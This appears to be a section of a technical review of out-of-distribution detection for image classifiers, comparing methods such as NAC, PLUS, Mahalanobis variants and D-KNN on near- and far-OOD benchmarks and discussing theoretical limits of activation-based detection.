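With the ResNet-50, no detector in the table beats the softmax probability on SSB-hard by as much as one point, and the plain Mahalanobis score is slightly worse than guessing. Pooling the images from SSB-hard and NINCO, instead of averaging the two datasets' results, would lower ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.2% to 74.0%, because SSB-hard has about eight times as many images.

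Detection performance also depends on the network. In *AdaSCALE* (2025), the adaptive version of SCALE reaches 87.2% on SSB-hard and 93.5% on NINCO with a RegNet-Y-16, but only 81.9% and 86.5% with a ResNeXt-50. A more accurate network isn't necessarily better at detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* finds that vision transformers are more accurate than ResNet-50s but no better at OOD detection.

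The hardest test is probably the set of 655 mislabelled images that Rozumnyi and colleagues found in ImageNet's validation set. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, every combination of classifier and post-hoc detector accepted most of them. NAC still ranked first among the 21 detectors on one of the two reported measures for one network, SwinV2-B.

### Near-OOD results for NAC

Liu and colleagues concentrate on far-OOD images. Their only near-OOD test is on CIFAR-10, where NAC-UE reaches 90.9%, against 90.6% for nearest neighbours. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, give a fuller picture. They propose a detector of their own and use NAC as a baseline. These are their AUROCs for CIFAR-100:

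| Detector | CIFAR-10 as OOD | Tiny ImageNet as OOD | Near average | Far average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAC | 72.02% | 79.86% | 75.94% | 87.07% |
| GEN | 79.38% | 83.25% | 81.31% | 79.68% |
| ReAct | 78.65% | 82.88% | 80.77% | 80.39% |
| Nearest neighbours | 77.02% | 83.34% | 80.18% | 82.40% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.75% | 82.55% | 80.15% | 82.92% |
| ViM | 72.21% | 77.76% | 74.98% | 81.70% |

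NAC ranks first among the 14 detectors compared on far-OOD images and tenth on near-OOD images. GEN, which uses only the softmax probabilities, scores more than 5 points higher than NAC on the near-OOD sets.

Canevaro and colleagues call NAC the best earlier post-hoc method on OpenOOD's CIFAR leaderboard. In their CIFAR-100 results, NAC has the highest overall average of the earlier detectors, at 83.4%, but that average covers four far-OOD datasets and only two near-OOD ones. If the two groups counted equally, NAC and the relative Mahalanobis distance would tie at 81.5%.

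A plausible cause of NAC's weakness is its dependence on early layers, which also made the bounding-box detector worse on near-OOD images. Nobody has published NAC's near-OOD results layer by layer, which would test this. Poor tuning is an unlikely cause, because the OOD validation images for CIFAR-100 come from held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet and so resemble the near-OOD test images more than the far-OOD ones.

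For ImageNet, Canevaro and colleagues tested only the full-spectrum setting, where the detector must also accept known classes in new styles or with added noise. On ImageNet-1K, NAC's AUROC averaged 59.5% on the near sets (52.5% on SSB-hard and 66.5% on NINCO) and 87.5% on the far sets. The relative Mahalanobis distance averaged 62.1% on the near sets and ASH 60.5%. On ImageNet-200, NAC's near-OOD average was 49.6%, so it seems to have scored drawings of known classes about the same as photographs of new ones. Neither paper reports NAC's near-OOD result on the standard ImageNet benchmark, but it would probably be higher because that setting is easier.

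### The class-feature explanation

Shin and Kim attribute the gap to how many of a class's typical features an input activates. Suppose a cat-dog classifier labels both a handwritten digit and a fox "dog". The digit activates few of the features typical of dogs, such as fur or a muzzle, so its logits and feature vector look unusual. The fox activates most of them, much as a dog would. A score that depends mainly on how strongly these features are active will separate the digit from dogs, but not the fox.

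Shin and Kim don't measure these activations directly. The closest measurements are in *Sparsity as a Key*, an earlier paper they wrote with Oh (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026). It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large set of directions in feature space and reconstructs each feature vector from only a few of them. Each direction belongs to one autoencoder neuron, whose activation is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction.

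For each ImageNet class, Oh and colleagues identified the autoencoder neurons with the highest average activation. OOD images that the classifier assigned to a class also activated that class's neurons, but less strongly than real members of the class did. For example, iNaturalist photographs labelled "plantpot" activated the plant-pot neurons and hardly affected the rosehip neurons.

These measurements support only part of the explanation. Oh and colleagues saw weaker activation on NINCO as well as on the far-OOD sets, so near-OOD images don't fully match ID images. The far-OOD iNaturalist photographs still activated the features of their predicted class considerably. Near-OOD and far-OOD images therefore seem to differ in degree, and Oh and colleagues give no numbers for the size of the difference.

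Results from other detectors also suggest that class information matters. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) finds that scores built from each class's feature statistics, such as the relative Mahalanobis distance, tend to do clearly better on near-OOD images. Canevaro and colleagues' detector describes each feature separately, as NAC does, but fits a separate model to each cluster of training images. Its average AUROC over the near and far sets rose from 46% with a single model for all of CIFAR-10 to 94% with ten clusters. NAC avoids this failure, probably because it weights activations by their effect on the predicted class.

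### Why averaging hides the difference

NAC averages over a whole layer, so its score barely changes when only a few neurons behave unusually, as may happen with a near-OOD image. Suppose 16 of the 2,048 neurons in a ResNet-50's last block respond to the features that distinguish a fox from a dog, and that an image of a fox lowers the coverage of each by 0.5. The layer's average falls by 16 × 0.5/2,048, or about 0.004. If the averages of familiar images follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, the AUROC is only about 55%. An average over just those 16 neurons would fall by 0.5, giving an AUROC of 96% even if the standard deviation were 0.2.

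Choosing the right neurons may not be enough, because the relevant features can be spread across many neurons. If a direction in feature space involves all 2,048 neurons equally, moving 4 units along it changes each neuron by only 0.09. Every neuron could then stay in a common state, and no average of single-neuron scores would detect the change.

One of Shin and Kim's experiments fits this idea. Across seven networks, Mahalanobis++ averaged a near-OOD AUROC of 77.8%. Adding a score based on the 16 most active ordinary neurons for each class raised it to 78.5%, while a score based on 16 autoencoder directions raised it to 79.7%. But they didn't test NAC, so nobody has shown directly that dilution causes NAC's near-OOD errors.

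### PLUS

Shin and Kim's remedy, PLUS (Per-class Low-dimensional sUbspace Signal), adds a class-specific distance to an existing detector's score. It works as follows:

1. Divide each training feature vector by its norm, and train a sparse autoencoder with 6,144 neurons on the results. Each reconstruction uses at most 32 of these neurons.
2. For each class, find the 16 autoencoder neurons with the highest average activation on that class's training images.
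3. Convert their 16 directions into perpendicular ones that span the same subspace.
4. Project the training features of the class onto this subspace, and compute their mean and covariance.
5. For a new image, project its normalized features onto the subspace of the predicted class. The signal z is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean within that subspace.
6. Standardize both z and the existing detector's score, using their means and standard deviations on correctly classified ID validation images. Add half of the standardized z to the standardized score. A high total means an unfamiliar input.

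For example, an image whose existing score is 1 standard deviation above average and whose z is 3 above average gets a total of 2.5. It counts as more unfamiliar than an image with values of 2 and 0, though the existing detector alone would rank them in the opposite order.

The subspace has to stay fixed because the autoencoder uses different neurons for different images of the same class. On the ViT-B/16, two such images share only about 5 of their 32 active neurons, based on the overlap that Shin and Kim measured. The subspace also has few enough dimensions to estimate a separate covariance for each class. PLUS uses at most 300 images per class, which is plenty for the 136 distinct entries of a 16-dimensional covariance matrix but far too few for the 2.1 million of a 2,048-dimensional one.

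PLUS raised the average near-OOD AUROC for all 18 detectors on all seven networks:

| Detector | ResNet-50, alone | ResNet-50, with PLUS | ViT-B/16, alone | ViT-B/16, with PLUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.17% | 81.34% | 53.21% | 70.51% |
| ReAct | 77.38% | 80.87% | 69.26% | 76.15% |
| Energy | 75.89% | 80.71% | 62.41% | 73.27% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.71% | 80.50% | 79.99% | 81.47% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 74.71% | 78.23% | 79.87% | 81.09% |
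| Mahalanobis | 55.44% | 68.50% | 79.03% | 80.94% |

PLUS most improves detectors that were failing, where almost any useful signal would help. With PLUS, ASH gains 17 points on the transformer but is still worse than the Mahalanobis score without PLUS. The strongest detectors on the transformer gain only 1 to 2 points. On the ResNet-50, the best combination (ASH with PLUS, 81.3%) only matches SCALE alone. However, SCALE needs OOD images for tuning, while PLUS needs only ID data and uses the same settings for every network.

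Near-OOD detection is still poor after the improvement. On the ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, the best combinations have an FPR95 of 61% to 63%. Shin and Kim use OpenOOD's code, so this probably means that a threshold that catches 95% of near-OOD images would also flag about three in five images from the training classes.

PLUS does little harm to the detection of far-OOD images. AUROC rose in 321 of 378 comparisons, and no drop exceeded about 1.8 points. Many of the drops were on Textures, where z alone had an AUROC of only about 74–78% with the transformers, compared with about 89% on iNaturalist. Shin and Kim say that close-ups of textures deviate little within the predicted class's subspace. This doesn't fit their general claim that far-OOD images fail to activate the features of their predicted class.

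### What produces the gain

Shin and Kim changed the subspace and the distance separately, always adding the result to Mahalanobis++. The table gives near-OOD AUROCs:

| Subspace | Covariance | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Mahalanobis++ alone) | – | 79.87% | 74.71% | 78.92% |
| Autoencoder, 16 most active | Separate for each class | 81.23% | 78.22% | 80.90% |
| Autoencoder, 16 most active | Shared by all classes | 80.61% | 74.79% | 80.35% |
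| Autoencoder, 16 random neurons | Separate for each class | 79.34% | 74.83% | 78.00% |
| 16 random directions | Separate for each class | 79.57% | 74.47% | 78.49% |
| Principal components of each class | Separate for each class | 81.64% | 76.69% | 81.42% |

Random directions bring no gain, so the subspace must match the class. Replacing the separate covariances with a shared one removes nearly all of the gain on the ResNet-50, but less than half of it on the two transformers.

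The autoencoder is less important. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a class's features vary most, gives better results than the autoencoder on five of the seven networks. The two methods' averages over all seven are almost identical (79.7%). Shin and Kim prefer the autoencoder because it is never more than 0.9 points behind the best alternative, while principal component analysis falls 1.9 points behind on one network.

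They also checked whether combining any two detectors would work as well. On the ResNet-50, adding z raised near-OOD AUROC by 4.8 points on average, compared with 1.9 for adding one of six strong existing detectors in the same way. Adding z to a pair of existing detectors improved the result for all 714 pairings of detectors and networks, so z evidently contains information that the other scores lack. But the advantage varies by network. On MaxViT-T, adding Mahalanobis++ helped at least as much as adding z for 8 of 17 detectors.

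### Scoring the autoencoder's neurons directly

Oh and colleagues use the autoencoder's activations themselves as the evidence, which makes their method closer in spirit to neuron coverage. Their autoencoder has 7,680 neurons, of which at most 128 are active for any image. For each class, they keep the 15% of neurons with the highest average activation. They divide the class's average activations by their sum to get a profile Q, and do the same with the new image's activations on these neurons to get P. The score is the KL divergence between the two:

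D = Σ_i P_i log(P_i / Q_i)

A high score means the image is unfamiliar. Suppose a class has three such neurons and a profile of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). An image with activations (6, 3, 1) has the same profile and scores 0. An image with activations (2, 3, 5) has the profile (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and scores 0.58.

An image with activations (3, 1.5, 0.5) also scores 0, although every neuron is half as active as in the first image. The score therefore does not change when all activations fall by the same proportion, even though Oh and colleagues found that OOD images activate these neurons less strongly. It captures only the other pattern they observed, that OOD images spread their activation more evenly over the neurons.

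On the ViT-B/16, this score has an AUROC of 79.0% on near-OOD images, the same as the plain Mahalanobis score and about a point below the relative Mahalanobis score. On Swin-T it reaches 76.8%, matching the softmax probability. Its main advantage is a lower FPR95 over the near and far sets together, at 41.0% on the ViT-B/16 compared with 43.4% for the relative Mahalanobis distance. Judging each neuron's share of the activation evidently didn't solve the near-OOD problem. PLUS instead measures how deviations in 16 directions occur together, which is closer to the Mahalanobis approach.

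Oh and colleagues' implementations of Mahalanobis++ and its relative version average 81.3% and 81.7% on the near sets with the ViT-B/16, while Shin and Kim measured 79.9% and 80.1%. The two papers' softmax results for SSB-hard and NINCO are identical, so the difference probably comes from how they implemented Mahalanobis++. This difference is about as large as the gain from PLUS, and 81.7% is higher than any PLUS combination on this network. Shin and Kim's comparisons with and without PLUS are still fair, because nothing else changes, but PLUS might add less to a better implementation of Mahalanobis++.

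### Leakage in near-OOD benchmarks

Some apparent near-OOD failures come from errors in the test. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector for scanned documents that had an AUROC of 32.6% on memos, which the benchmark labeled near-OOD. But the classifier's training data and the detector's sample of familiar documents both included memos. The detector correctly treated memos as familiar, and the benchmark counted this as an error.

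Balachandran removed the memos, retrained the classifier and refitted the detector, whose AUROC rose to 91.1%. On the same class, the Mahalanobis score improved from 55.5% to 93.7%, and nearest neighbours from 63.4% to 92.4%.

With this kind of leak, a linear classifier trained with labelled examples can separate the supposed OOD class almost perfectly, because the network learned to recognize that class. Detectors fitted only to ID data do badly, because that data includes the class. Balachandran's test flags a leak if the linear classifier's AUROC is at least 95% and the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors has an AUROC below 65%. In trials with known answers, the test detected 18 of 20 leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases.

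Balachandran then applied the test to 24 common pairings of CIFAR classifiers with OOD sets, and it flagged only one, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. Balachandran considers this a hard pair rather than a leak, because CIFAR-100's narrow categories cover much of what CIFAR-10's broad ones contain. A vision transformer reached 91.9% on the same pair, which supports that view. Still, the overlap makes CIFAR-10 a questionable example of unfamiliar images for this classifier, and NAC's worst near-OOD result for CIFAR-100 was on CIFAR-10.

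Results from custom benchmarks that relabel a training class as OOD are therefore the most in doubt. These include results from an earlier study by Balachandran, where this leak caused the reported near-OOD weakness. The OpenOOD results for CIFAR seem unaffected. Balachandran didn't audit SSB-hard or NINCO, but both consist of classes outside ImageNet-1K, so a classifier trained only on ImageNet-1K shouldn't have this problem.

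A network may have seen the OOD classes during pretraining, and this test isn't designed to detect that. SSB-hard's classes come from the larger ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K has probably learned to recognize them. The same applies to Oh and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment. It used a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which also includes the classes of Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. ViM's near-OOD average was 88.5% with this transformer, compared with 75.0% for the ResNet-18 in Canevaro and colleagues' comparison. Some of that improvement may come from pretraining on the Tiny ImageNet classes, although the transformer is also larger and more accurate.

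## Whether atypical activations show that an input is out of distribution

All the detectors described so far use unusual activations, features or logits as evidence that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues argue that this inference is unsound for any classifier trained only on in-distribution classes, and that a better scoring formula can't fix it.

### The argument and the first experiments

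The argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier for features that separate its own classes and gives it no reason to learn others.
2. An OOD input may differ from the training images only in features that the classifier never learned, so its activations can be typical.
3. An ID input may be ambiguous, so its activations or logits can be atypical.
4. Even if the network has learned a feature that would expose an OOD input, ID data alone don't show which of its many features to check.

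Steps 2 and 3 imply that atypical activations are neither necessary nor sufficient for an input to be OOD. A detector based on them could still be useful if OOD inputs with typical activations and in-distribution inputs with atypical activations were both rare.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks). When they showed it images of dogs, the features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats in a two-dimensional plot. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from in-distribution images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above the 50% expected from chance. In a similar test, a small network trained on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

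These examples are deliberately extreme. A classifier can tell cats from airplanes without features that separate cats from dogs, whereas an ImageNet classifier has to distinguish more than a hundred dog breeds. But larger networks can fail in the same way. On the "striped" category of Textures, logit-based scores from ImageNet networks did about as well as guessing.

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, proposed the related idea that networks respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network with no neurons that had learned to respond to wings would then be unable to distinguish a dog with wings from an ordinary dog. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) warns that detectors relying only on familiar features will consistently miss such cases.

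For step 3, Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given several valid labels. Networks were much less certain about these than about other ID images. Logit-based scores barely separated them from the images in *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023), which come from new classes but otherwise differ little from ImageNet. The AUROC was about 60%.

### Missing features and unused features

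An OOD image can escape detection because the network lacks the relevant feature (step 2) or because the detector lacks information about which feature to use (step 4). To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the penultimate features of both ID and OOD images. They call it an oracle because a real detector has no labelled OOD images to learn from. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle still made errors with all four networks they tested, two ResNets and two vision transformers. They describe these errors as irreducible for any feature-based detector.

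The oracle is linear, so a nonlinear detector could in principle beat it. Suppose that a single feature is near −2 for cats, near 2 for dogs and near 0 for an OOD class. If the three groups are symmetric around 0, no linear score beats 50%, but the distance to the nearest class mean separates the OOD images perfectly. Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours and coverage are all nonlinear. In practice, none of the six detectors in Li and colleagues' later comparison beat the oracle on ImageNet-OOD.

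Balachandran's measurements suggest that the larger problem is often that detectors don't use information already present in the network's features. With features from a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples separated CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 95.3%. On the same features, the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors reached only 63.5%.

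Balachandran also proves why this happens in a simple case, where the ID and OOD features are Gaussian with the same covariance and different means. The Mahalanobis AUROC then depends on how far apart the means are, measured in standard deviations, but not on the direction of the shift. For example, suppose there are 512 independent features with variance 1, and the OOD mean is 3 standard deviations away in one direction:

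| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier that knows the direction | 98% |
| Squared distance along that direction only | 97% |
| Squared distance over 16 directions that include it | 82% |
| Squared distance over all 512 directions | 58% |

Li and colleagues tried to find the useful directions in real networks. They ran principal component analysis on the ID and OOD features together and kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the highest Mahalanobis AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the two transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. The gain is probably a little inflated, because they chose the number of components using the same AUROC they report.

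The choice also didn't transfer to other OOD datasets. With the smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the detector significantly worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Choosing directions this way therefore requires knowing what kind of OOD image to expect.

ID data can still help choose directions. PLUS selects 16 directions for each class without any OOD images, and it improved near-OOD detection on every network tested. But the relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which also use ID data to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions, brought little or no improvement on the transformers in Li and colleagues' tests.

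### A better description of the training data

A detector that describes the ID features more accurately can be worse at detecting OOD inputs. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which ID values have mean 0, OOD values have mean 2, and both have variance 1. A detector that uses the exact ID distribution flags values far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of 85.5%. A detector that wrongly places the ID mean far below 0 flags only high values and has an AUROC of 92.1%, but this would fall to 7.9% if the OOD mean were −2.

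A similar effect appeared in a ResNet-50. Gradually replacing the measured covariance in the Mahalanobis score with the identity matrix made the Gaussian model fit in-distribution features less well, yet the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. Similarly, more detailed coverage histograms may describe the training data better without improving detection.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove more generally that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter. Intuitively, for any detector there could be an OOD set whose inputs it scores like ID inputs. This limit applies to every kind of detector, not just those based on classifiers. A detector's usefulness depends on how well its assumptions fit the OOD inputs it actually receives.

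Training on examples of OOD images makes the assumption explicit. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognize keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "OOD". The network then recognized bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as OOD, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### How far the argument reaches shaping and coverage

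Step 2 applies fully to ReAct, ASH and SCALE when they edit the penultimate layer. Their scores depend on the image only through its feature vector, so images of a fox and a dog with the same feature vector get the same score, however the method clips or scales the activations.

Logit-based scores can also lose information that the features contain. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes that small weights in the last layer suppress features that would help separate known from unknown classes. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 5 on foxes but weights of about 0.01 for every class, so it adds only about 0.05 to each logit. The paper's detector uses the features both before and after multiplication by the weights, and ablations show that both contribute.

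Coverage is less susceptible to this problem. It also multiplies activations by weights, but it then compares each neuron's value with that neuron's own values on training images. A neuron with small weights can therefore affect the average as much as any other if the sigmoid is steep enough to spread out its states.

A coverage score can also use earlier layers, which the oracle did not use. Each layer is computed from the one before it, so a difference between two images that is lost in one layer can't reappear in a later one. An earlier layer may still contain a difference that is missing from the penultimate features, so the oracle's error doesn't limit a multi-layer coverage score. The gradients matter less, because in the penultimate layer they add no information beyond the feature vector.

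Earlier layers help detect some kinds of OOD images more than others. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the highest activation in each of its four blocks. For images from the other six classes, these values were largely the same as for ID images in the early blocks and differed only in later blocks. Values for SVHN images, which show house numbers, differed clearly from those for ID images in the early blocks and less in the later ones.

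This fits the benchmark results for coverage, which detects digits and textures well but new objects in ordinary photographs poorly. However, the highest activation is a crude summary of a layer, so the early blocks may contain finer differences between known and new objects that it doesn't capture.

### Inputs far from all training data

Inputs that are far from everything in the training data can also look familiar. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, prove this for classifiers with ReLU neurons and scores based on softmax probabilities. The proof takes an input and multiplies one of its coordinates by an ever larger number:

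1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, its logits are a linear function of the input, Vx + a.
2. As the coordinate grows, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. If V has no zero entries in that region, every logit goes to plus or minus infinity.
4. The softmax saturates, so the largest probability settles at a fixed value and stops responding to the distance from the training data.

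If no two logits grow at the same rate, this fixed value is 100%. For example, suppose three logits change by 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 per unit of the coordinate and the constants are zero. The leading class then has a probability of 95% when the coordinate is 10 and practically 100% when it is 100.

The theorem also covers three measures that can combine predictions from several networks: the variance of the class probabilities, the entropy of the average prediction, and an estimate of mutual information. All three converge to fixed values, which don't necessarily indicate complete confidence.

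Energy, distance and coverage scores are outside the theorem, but the same steps suggest how they would behave:

- The energy score follows the largest logit. In the example it rises from about 5 to 50, so the input looks more and more familiar. If all three rates were negative, it would fall without limit instead.
- The Mahalanobis distance grows without limit as long as some penultimate feature keeps growing, so it would eventually flag the input.
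- ReAct caps every activation in the penultimate layer, so its score would settle at a fixed value.
- Coverage would push the states of the growing neurons toward 0 or 1. If many training images also produce states near those ends, the input could look familiar.

Real images can't reach this limit, because pixel values have a maximum. The result is more relevant to data such as medical measurements, which motivated the work. Ulmer and Cinà illustrate it on synthetic two-dimensional points and leave open whether it extends to GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that is common in transformers. The theorem still rules out treating softmax confidence as a general measure of distance from the training data.

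### Simple images that pass as familiar

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, report that some detectors miss MNIST digits even when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-100 photographs. They call this the simplicity paradox, because the same detectors can do well on OOD images with more complex content. Their AUROCs show that the failures depend on both the detector and the network:

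| Detector | WideResNet-28-10 | DenseNet-101 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 99.4% | 76.5% | 94.7% |
| Energy | 99.8% | 88.6% | 96.9% |
| ReAct | 99.8% | 89.4% | 96.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.9% |
| ViM | 66.8% | 92.7% | 62.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 95.4% | 98.6% | 87.9% |
| D-KNN | 99.3% | 98.1% | 91.2% |

Peng and colleagues propose that training concentrates most of the variation in the features in the few directions that separate the classes. Digits deviate in the remaining directions, but those deviations are too small to affect an ordinary distance much. Their detector, D-KNN, splits the normalized features into these two sets of directions, measures the nearest-neighbour distance in each, then standardizes the two distances and averages them.

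D-KNN improves on nearest neighbours with two of the networks, which supports the explanation. ViM's results are harder to explain this way. Its residual penalty is based on similar low-variation directions, but with the WideResNet it lowers the energy score's AUROC from 99.8% to 66.8%, so the digits can't simply have large deviations in those directions.

Weak activations may be a better explanation for the WideResNet and the ResNet-18. The Mahalanobis score could miss inputs with short feature vectors while the energy score detects them, as with Müller and Hein's synthetic images. The DenseNet doesn't fit this explanation as well, because the energy score performs worse there and ViM performs better. Feature norms would help test the idea, but Peng and colleagues don't report them.

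D-KNN also detects CIFAR-100 photographs with added Gaussian noise, with an AUROC of 94.9%. Peng and colleagues compare this with 79.7% for the softmax probability, though ordinary nearest neighbours already reached 93.4%. They count detecting the noise as a success because it could reveal a broken camera, but it would be an error under OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting.

### Networks with richer features

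Pretraining addresses step 2 by encouraging the network to learn features beyond those that separate its final classes. Li and colleagues cite Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), among others, as evidence that larger models and pretraining reliably improve benchmark results. For example, Ren and colleagues' pretrained transformer did much better than their ordinary network on CIFAR-100.

Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes helps. On ImageNet-OOD, an ordinary ResNet-50 with the softmax score had an FPR95 of 77%. ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, had an FPR95 of 56% with the same score and 45% with the maximum logit. Even with this network, the linear oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below 100%.

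Scaling also doesn't resolve step 4. The best of the six detectors still performed well below the oracle as networks grew, and choosing the best components for the Mahalanobis distance closed much of the gap. A large network may well have features that distinguish foxes from dogs, but a detector still has to give them enough weight.

In a test of 54 models, Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose sharply for the best models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images. Pretraining on the OOD classes helps if inputs in deployment also resemble the pretraining data, but the higher AUROC is little evidence of how well a model detects classes absent from all of its training data.

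### What a detector should detect

Other researchers question whether out-of-distribution inputs are the right thing to detect. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose detecting the inputs that a deployed model can't classify correctly, whatever the cause. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticizes papers that claim to detect a classifier's mistakes but test only whether their methods detect a shift in the data.

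The choice of target changes the right response to the same image. For a classifier trained on clear photographs of cats and dogs, a detector should respond as follows:

| Image and predicted label | Target: new classes | Target: any shift | Target: wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog, labelled "dog" | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Clear dog, labelled "cat" | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Noisy dog, labelled "dog" | Accept | Flag | Accept |
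| Noisy dog, labelled "cat" | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| Fox, labelled "dog" | Flag | Flag | Flag |

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that most work uses the first target. It also gives a broader definition that covers inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

Changing which images count as in-distribution (ID) can reverse the ranking of two detectors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compares the softmax probability with GradNorm. The softmax probability's FPR95 was 27.5 points worse than GradNorm's when all validation images counted as ID, but 16.6 points better when only correctly classified images did.

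The 95% threshold helps explain such a large change. If a classifier mislabels 24% of ID images, a threshold that accepts 95% of all ID images must accept at least 79% of the mislabelled ones. Mislabelled images tend to have low softmax confidence, so accepting them requires a low threshold, which also accepts many OOD images.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky note that complex detectors do about as well as the softmax probability, or worse, at detecting inputs the classifier mislabels. In their own experiments, they also found that detectors respond more to changes in appearance than to new classes, and that recent methods help minimally in detecting new classes. The result for mislabeled inputs partly reflects the mix of errors. A ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy mislabels about 10,800 of OpenOOD's 45,000 ImageNet test images, nearly twice as many images as NINCO contains. A test that pooled the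 two sets would therefore depend mostly on ordinary mistakes, which softmax confidence is good at finding.

Judging detectors by whether they flag inputs the classifier mislabels weakens step 3 of Li and colleagues' argument. Flagging an ambiguous in-distribution image is then often right, because the classifier is more likely to mislabel it. But the classifier can be uncertain about an image with several valid labels and still label it correctly, so some of the objection remains.

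The new target does not affect step 2. Every label the classifier can give a fox is wrong, so a detector still has to flag the fox, and it will fail if the fox's activations look like a dog's. Coverage also gains no obvious advantage from the new target. When Franke and colleagues tested it on regression, it predicted errors on familiar inputs poorly.
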